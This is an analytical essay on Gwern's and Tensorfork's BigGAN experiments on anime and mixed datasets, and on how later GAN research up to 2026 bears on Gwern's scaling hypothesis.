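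The images from before the collapse were fairly good, but had more visible flaws than StyleGAN's. A 256-pixel StyleGAN would have cost about $400. Gwern thought BigGAN handled complicated details such as hats and hair ornaments better than StyleGAN did. But the bugs remained unfixed, which made the risk of losing a run to collapse too great for a larger project, and Gwern went no further until Tensorfork had access to Google's hardware.

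### Tensorfork's larger runs

Tensorfork used compare_gan, Google's published collection of GAN code, which includes a reimplementation of BigGAN. The group trained this version at 256 pixels, first on the non-explicit part of Danbooru2019 and then also on anime portraits and art from e621, a website for furry illustrations, for a total of more than three million images. The run used 256 processor cores and the full minibatch of 2,048, and lasted 607,250 iterations, until 15 May 2020. Gwern announced the model in *May 2020 News* (2020) as a prototype called Ganbooru.

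The samples were still rough, but they were the group's best anime images up to then, though Aydao's This Anime Does Not Exist later surpassed them. Gwern took the samples as proof that BigGAN could model anime in general, which the group's enlarged StyleGAN 2 had failed to do. The configuration file shows that the group gave the images random labels, so the model lacked the class information that the original BigGAN relied on.

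This run used the same width and minibatch size as Brock and colleagues' best ImageNet models and lasted more than three times as long. But Tensorfork had added a safeguard, called flood loss or stop loss, that paused the discriminator's training whenever it did too well. The safeguard appears to have been needed, because adding the extra datasets partway through badly destabilized the models. These models gradually recovered, but other versions that gave the discriminator an additional training task did not recover.

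Shawn Presser gave the safeguard even more credit. In a GitHub note posted as shawwn, Presser described a later run in which the program set the discriminator's loss on an image to zero if it fell below 0.2, so that the image caused no update. A threshold of 0.15 still seemed to end in collapse, but with 0.2 the model had trained for two months and was still improving. The note shows that Tensorfork's BigGANs could still collapse, but it does not name the dataset, so it leaves open what happens with 100 million images.

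Gwern's strongest evidence comes from what Tensorfork called its "chaos runs". For these, the group combined ImageNet, Nvidia's FFHQ faces, Danbooru2019, several sets of anime crops and YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs. The combined dataset had about 110 million images, most of them from Flickr. The conventional wisdom was that each collection needed its own model and that such a mixture would make training unstable, but Gwern had read the JFT-300M result and expected otherwise.

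Both StyleGAN 2 and BigGAN trained stably on the mixture. StyleGAN 2 underfitted so severely that its images were mostly suggestive blobs. BigGAN improved steadily, but its images were still not great when the group stopped training, well before convergence. Gwern counts this as a replication of the JFT-300M result.

The argument from the stability of the chaos runs is weak. StyleGAN 2's blobs show that a model can be stable while learning very little, and Brock and colleagues had already made BigGAN stable on ImageNet by weakening it. Gwern gives no scores or iteration counts for the chaos runs, so it is unclear whether BigGAN trained past the point at which it would have collapsed on ImageNet. Gwern also doesn't say whether the stop loss was on. The runs do contradict the prediction that a huge, mixed dataset would make a GAN diverge almost at once.

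### The missing 1

Tensorfork's BigGANs also had a bug. The group could load DeepMind's finished generator into compare_gan and get good images, but the models it trained from scratch were always worse. Presser eventually found the bug by comparing compare_gan with DeepMind's model one operation at a time.

The error was in the multiplier γ. In the original BigGAN, γ(c) is 1 plus a learned adjustment, so at the start of training each normalization layer passes on its feature maps at roughly their normal strength. The code in compare_gan left out the 1, so the multipliers began near zero and every layer nearly erased its own output until the generator learned to correct this. Presser fixed the error with a single line that added 1.0 to γ.

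Gwern's two pages describe the bug differently. *Making Anime With BigGAN* places the missing 1 in "an image processing step", which sounds like a fault in preparing the data. *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* says that γ started at 0 in the batch normalization layers described above. Presser's code matches the second description.

It is uncertain how much damage the bug did. Gwern calls it the apparent fatal flaw, and Presser says it was why compare_gan's version of BigGAN-deep never worked, but Tensorfork's anime run used the ordinary BigGAN. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues matched the original BigGAN's FID on ImageNet at 128 pixels using the same Google code, so the bug was evidently not fatal at that size. They also found that random cropping, compare_gan's default way of preparing images, lowered the Inception Score. Tensorfork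 had also used random cropping, and discovered only later in 2020 that it seriously destabilized both BigGAN and StyleGAN.

The bug helps Gwern's argument by offering an explanation for the poor pictures other than the limits of GANs. It also weakens the argument, because it means that the stable model was handicapped, and on ImageNet the weaker models had also been the stable ones.

### Does the discriminator memorize?

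Gwern argues that more data should help because a discriminator can memorize a small dataset. It can then reject any image it doesn't recognize without learning what makes an image realistic, so the generator gets little useful guidance, however good its images are.

Brock and colleagues had tested for memorization on ImageNet, using discriminators that had not yet collapsed. These classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50 to 55% of real images held back from training, which is roughly chance. The researchers concluded that the discriminator was memorizing the training images, and considered this compatible with its role, which is to give the generator a useful signal and not to generalize.

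An online forum post, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, pointed out that a score near 50% is odder than it looks. A discriminator that had simply memorized its training set should call every unfamiliar image fake and score close to 0%, while one that had learned what real photographs look like should score close to 100%. The post tentatively suggested that the network behaves more or less nonsensically on anything other than its training images and the generator's output.

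*StyleGAN2-ADA*, a 2020 Nvidia paper, provides better evidence that memorization does harm. Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained StyleGAN 2 on subsets of different sizes from the same collection of faces. The fewer images they used, the sooner the discriminator overfitted and quality began to fall. Only the amount of data changed, so this is the controlled comparison that the JFT-300M work lacks. Randomly altering the images shown to the discriminator, which makes them harder to memorize, gave good results with only a few thousand images. But the largest set had 140,000 images, counting mirrored copies, so the experiment shows the effect of scarce data and doesn't establish whether going from one million images to 300 million has the same kind of effect.

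In a reply to the forum post, Gwern noted that the JFT-300M run made only about 3.4 passes through the collection, since 500,000 iterations at 2,048 images each cover about a billion images. By the same arithmetic, a BigGAN that collapses on ImageNet after 165,000 iterations has made about 260 passes through its data, and Gwern's portrait model had made about 176 by its last good checkpoint. If memorization causes collapse, the stability of the JFT-300M run is unsurprising, because the discriminator had little chance to memorize the images.

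It is unclear how such a discriminator taught the generator at all, because Gwern had come to think that discriminators work mainly by memorizing. In the explanation Gwern sketched in the same reply, the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each real image. As the generator's output gets closer to the image, the discriminator pushes it away from a smaller and smaller region. The generator never reproduces the image, but it learns to make plausible images that lie between the real ones. This seems to require many passes over each image, and the discriminator saw each JFT-300M image only three or four times.

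Gwern offered this explanation as a guess, and a coding error had already invalidated one piece of evidence for it. When Gwern used a discriminator to rank real anime images, the strange order had looked like a sign of memorization, but the ranking code was wrong. The corrected version worked much better, though its rankings still did not really match how realistic the images were.

With enough data, the discriminator may stop memorizing and learn something more general about real images. Brock and colleagues ran a held-out test on ImageNet that could check this on JFT-300M. Gwern doubted that they had run it there, because they had spent most of their time getting BigGAN to work.

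## From GANs to the scaling hypothesis, and how the lesson has held up, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020, the month Tensorfork's BigGAN run on anime ended, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Gwern responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what such models implied for AI as a whole. It covers GANs only briefly. Gwern explained their influence more fully in a 2022 forum discussion, and also predicted there that GANs would work well if someone made a serious effort to scale them up, which several groups have since tried to do.

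### The blessings of scale and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern argues that deep learning reverses the usual pattern in research, where small problems are manageable and large ones impossible. With a bigger network, more data, more computing power and a harder task, training becomes faster and more stable, and the model generalizes better. Gwern calls these effects the "blessings of scale".

The scaling hypothesis goes much further, holding that general intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied enough experience at a scale that was out of reach in 2020. In the strong version, researchers still have to find an architecture that scales, such as self-attention or convolutions, but then they just train larger and larger networks. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, which expected to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, even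 if each could then be scaled up.

Gwern suggests that scale works because a large network contains a vast number of smaller models of its data. The models that memorize examples or pick up superficial patterns are the quickest to learn, and they are good enough on a small dataset. For example, a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. As the number of sums grows, storing them takes too much space, and the network does better by learning to add. Gwern later gave a similar explanation for unstable GANs, blaming datasets small enough to memorize.

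The essay's main evidence is GPT-3. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, using much the same design as GPT-2 at 117 times the size, and found that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the returns from size to fall off by about 100 billion parameters. Instead, GPT-3 continued the kind of curve that smaller models had followed:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

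L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing power would lower the loss to about 1.24. Researchers can use such curves to estimate an improvement before paying for it, but not to predict which abilities will come with it. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers when GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

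GANs appear in the essay's long list of supporting examples. Branwen writes in one clause that BigGAN becomes stable on datasets as large as JFT-300M and benefits from very large minibatches, and in another that a deep enough mapping network lets StyleGAN separate image features. The second is an odd example of scale, because the mapping network's eight layers hold only about 2.1 million of the generator's 26.2 million parameters. Both examples concern models from industrial laboratories, and the essay's case would be almost as strong without them.

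### What Gwern took from the history of GANs

The forum discussion in late 2022 was about Cicero, Meta's program that plays the board game Diplomacy. One commenter, a computer scientist with a background in industrial research, offered GANs as a counterexample to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. In the commenter's view, GANs succeeded because someone had cleverly combined two networks.

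Gwern replied that watching GAN research firsthand, from its beginnings in 2014 to its decline around 2020, had "played a considerable role" in forming the scaling hypothesis. Gwern was crediting the history of the whole field, most of which was other people's work. The anime experiments gave Gwern a close view of it but make up only a small part of the argument.

Gwern first noted that people may have invented something like the GAN before 2014, including Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s and a blogger in 2009. If the idea was what mattered, Gwern asked, why had it achieved so little until computers were fast enough? The commenter answered that every working idea looks old to someone who searches widely enough, and that neural networks also existed long before deep learning took off. The history suggests that the idea needed computing power to succeed, but it can't show whether computing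 power alone would have been enough.

The successful GANs had also used a great deal of computing power. BigGAN trained on as many as 512 processor cores. Training StyleGAN once took much less, but Gwern pointed out that Nvidia's team had developed it through hundreds or thousands of full training runs. Those runs produced a better design, which beat the older generator at nearly the same size. The example therefore supports using computing power for research more than it supports making models larger.

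Gwern added that very different designs all seemed to work once they were large. In 2022 Google had two text-to-image systems, Imagen and Parti. Imagen is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Parti is autoregressive, which means it builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. Gwern could not tell their samples apart, and concluded that what mattered was their shared use of huge amounts of data, parameters and computing power. But the comparison covers only designs that teams had already found ways to train at that size, because designs that could not get that far produced no samples to compare.

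Gwern also claimed that in several fields the apparent progress from better designs vanished once reviewers controlled for computing power, data and model size. The commenter objected that such controls do not measure cleverness, since a curve may be smooth only because researchers keep finding better designs and settings. The commenter asked for an analysis that also controlled for those improvements, and maintained that the first modern GAN was a clear break with earlier methods, regardless of what drove progress afterwards.

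### A comparison of GANs on equal terms

Gwern claimed that fair comparisons of GANs, with the same code and equal tuning, had found that architecture made little difference to the best scores. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues ran such a comparison at Google in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tested seven GAN loss functions and a variational autoencoder, a non-adversarial image model, on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 and the CelebA faces. For each model and collection, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best one 50 times from different starting weights. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 GPU-years.

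No loss function was best on every dataset. WGAN-GP, which Gwern had used for many of the early anime faces, had the best FID on CelebA (30.0) but the worst of any GAN on the digits (20.3, compared with 6.7 for the best). A "bad" loss function could beat a "good" one if it was given many more attempts at tuning. Lucic and colleagues concluded that progress might come more from computing power and tuning than from fundamental changes in the algorithm.

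This supports Gwern less than it appears to. The study used essentially one architecture throughout, so it could not test whether architecture mattered. The loss function did matter on the faces, where the original GAN loss scored 65.6 at its best settings, more than twice WGAN-GP's figure. The study also used the extra computing power to search through settings, not to train larger models. Lucic and colleagues warned that bigger networks and harder data might reveal larger differences.

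*StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark that put 30 GANs into one software library, found that StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were harder to train than BigGAN when the image classes differed greatly. Tensorfork had seen the same difference earlier.

### Did GANs fail?

By 2022, diffusion and autoregressive models had replaced GANs in the most ambitious image generators. In *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, written that year, Gwern argues that this was largely an accident. The few people willing to train very large GANs had moved on to other work or, like Tensorfork, had gotten stuck on ordinary bugs. Those who kept scaling up image models happened to prefer other kinds.

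Gwern found little evidence that GANs scaled worse than their rivals. Nobody had published a scaling law for GANs, and the rivals' scaling laws were modest. Papers that called GANs unstable tended to cite much older experiments on small datasets. Gwern asked researchers and online forums for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none. The lack of examples is weak evidence, because by Gwern's account hardly anyone had tried, and researchers often leave failures unpublished. Apart from JFT-300M and Tensorfork's chaos runs, there was almost no evidence either way.

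Researchers also had a technical reason to prefer diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images during training, so its target is fixed, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that keeps changing. But a diffusion model usually runs its network tens or hundreds of times to make one image, while a GAN runs its generator once. In the forum discussion, Gwern predicted that GANs would work well too if people put real effort into improving them and ran them at a similar scale, and that they would be much faster.

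### Larger GANs and better GANs

Sauer and colleagues had already made some progress with StyleGAN-XL, tripling the model's size after changing how they trained it. It matched a leading diffusion model on ImageNet at 512 pixels after 400 GPU-days of training, compared with 1,914 for the diffusion model. But its scores may overstate its image quality, because its discriminator used networks already trained on ImageNet and FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this overlap can improve FID without making images look better to people.

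Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested size and design separately in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They adapted StyleGAN 2 to generate 64-pixel images from written descriptions, and eventually turned it into a new model, GigaGAN. They trained the first three versions below for the same number of steps.

| Version | Parameters | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN 2 with text input | 27.8 million | 29.91 |
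| The same design, enlarged | 158.9 million | 34.07 |
| Redesigned model | 164.0 million | 13.67 |
| Redesigned model, enlarged and trained for longer | 652.5 million | 9.18 |

Kang and colleagues found that making StyleGAN 2 nearly six times larger made its images worse, while a redesigned model of about the same size had less than half the FID. The redesign included attention layers, filters that adapt to the description, and a discriminator that evaluates the image at several resolutions. It also used CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text. Like Aydao, they turned off style mixing and path length regularization. They then quadrupled the number of parameters and trained for 13.5 times as many steps, which improved the results further.

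GigaGAN had about a billion parameters, including a second network that enlarged its images. It made a 512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds, while the diffusion model Stable Diffusion took 2.9 seconds. Its FID was also slightly better, at 9.09 against 9.62. But Kang and colleagues acknowledged that its images were less realistic than those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and matched the descriptions less closely, even though DALL-E 2 had a worse FID.

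Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN-T*, also changed the design before increasing the scale. When they simply made the generator much deeper, mode collapse occurred early in training. They solved this with layers that start with almost no influence and gain it gradually, and they also replaced the discriminator. In small tests, the full set of changes lowered FID from 51.88 to 20.52, and the new discriminator accounted for more than half of the gain. They then trained a model with about a billion parameters on 250 million captioned images, and saw no instability as the model grew. It beat the best diffusion models at 64 pixels but trailed them at 256. Its training used about a quarter of the total computing power used for Stable Diffusion.

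These results support Gwern's claim that GANs could learn from huge, varied datasets and remain fast. They also show that the older StyleGAN designs could not do this just by being made larger.

### Stability without scale

Huang and colleagues improved GANs without making them larger. One of them was Gwern's former collaborator Aaron Gokaslan. With the usual loss, a discriminator can sometimes separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary. The generator then does well by pushing everything just across it, which leads to mode collapse. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss that compares generated and real images in pairs:

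$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

In this formula, the discriminator D gives higher scores to images that look generated. It is trained to raise the quantity, and the generator is trained to lower it. Because each generated image has to look as real as a particular real one, the discriminator keeps a boundary near every real image. R3GAN also penalizes the discriminator if its score changes sharply with small changes in real or generated images.

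On a test with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, a GAN trained with the new loss and both penalties produced all 1,000, while one trained with the usual loss and the same penalties produced 693. Training diverged with either loss when the penalty applied only to real images, as it does in StyleGAN.

The more stable loss let the team replace StyleGAN 2's layers with modern ones. In short runs with about 25 million parameters in each network, FID on the FFHQ faces fell from 7.52 to 7.05. A fully trained R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN 2. More data may also stabilize GANs, but these results make it hard to attribute instability only to small models and datasets, as Gwern had. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet at high resolution or on text-to-image generation.

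### A scaling law for GANs

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, supplied the kind of scaling law that Gwern had found missing. They built both networks from transformers, the attention-based design behind GPT-3, and trained them on compressed versions of ImageNet pictures. Across four model sizes, larger models did consistently better, and the results roughly followed this curve:

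$$\text{FID}(C) \approx 3.52 \times 10^5 \times C^{-0.456}$$

Here C is the total training compute, in billions of operations. Within the tested range, doubling C cut FID by about 27%.

This steady improvement depended on two fixes. The generator's early layers did almost nothing until Hyun and colleagues gave them their own training signal. Larger models also often diverged when they used the same settings as smaller ones, which the team fixed by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. They note that diffusion transformers scale without such changes. GANs were therefore harder to scale, as the researchers Gwern criticised had believed, but a fairly simple rule removed much of the difficulty.

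Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 pixels. The best diffusion-type model in their comparison reached 1.35, but had to run its network hundreds of times per image. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the single-pass FID to 1.94 with a deeper network and an objective that encourages the generator to learn one particular route from noise to images.

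GANs are no longer the only fast image generators. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 from a single pass, without using a GAN. Adversarial training is still used as a component of other systems. *ROAD* (2026), for example, applies it to distillation, which trains a fast model to do in one step what a slower one does in many. Autoregressive models, diffusion models and the closely related flow models still lead image generation.

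### How Gwern has graded the forecasts

Gwern returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022 and added notes in 2025. In 2022, Gwern wrote that scaling had continued to work and that the curves had not bent. But Gwern also wrote that no one had expected diffusion models to "come out of nowhere in June 2020" and take over. Gwern had not seen anyone even try to explain in hindsight why they should have. Gwern had expected BigGAN to scale well. The scaling hypothesis could suggest that some scalable design would succeed, but it was little help in choosing one.

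As with GANs, Gwern expected scale to fix a stubborn fault in image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after small, deliberate changes to it. In 2022, Gwern predicted that the largest vision models would overcome this without special defences. Critics objected at the time that training directly on images altered this way helped much more than adding data. In a 2025 note, Gwern called the prediction "not yet proven" and added that researchers had abandoned the work, partly because they had turned to small models.

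Gwern had also suggested that even simpler networks might replace transformers, since the differences between designs would disappear at scale. In 2025 this was "still plausible", but those networks remained distinctly inferior and nobody was using them in practice. Gwern considered the most important error to be the 2022 review's prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. ChatGPT then set off a rush to offer that access.

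An editor's note dated 19 October 2025 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is more favourable. It gives "Roughly, yes" as the answer to the essay's original question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race toward models 100 times larger, trained on many kinds of data and then on thousands of tasks.

A machine-learning practitioner has recently given a more sceptical account, in which simply enlarging a model usually fails. Scaling helps only when the objective, data, architecture, training method and engineering are all good enough and remain so as the model grows. Language models have an unusually good objective, because predicting text directly measures how well they have learned it. A GAN's objective is much more fragile, since either network can overpower the other. This account explains the GAN results since 2021 better than the idea that design hardly matters, because GigaGAN, StyleGAN-T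 and the transformer GANs all needed fixes before making them larger helped.

Gwern spent years working on GANs but set out their lesson in detail only after GPT-3 had succeeded, when it was easier to see scale as the cause. Results from a single family of image models can disprove the claim that large, varied datasets always make GANs unstable, but they can't establish a rule for AI in general. Most of the support for such a rule comes from language models, where researchers could forecast a larger model's loss before training it. Even those forecasts are about errors in predicting text, while the scaling hypothesis is about general intelligence.
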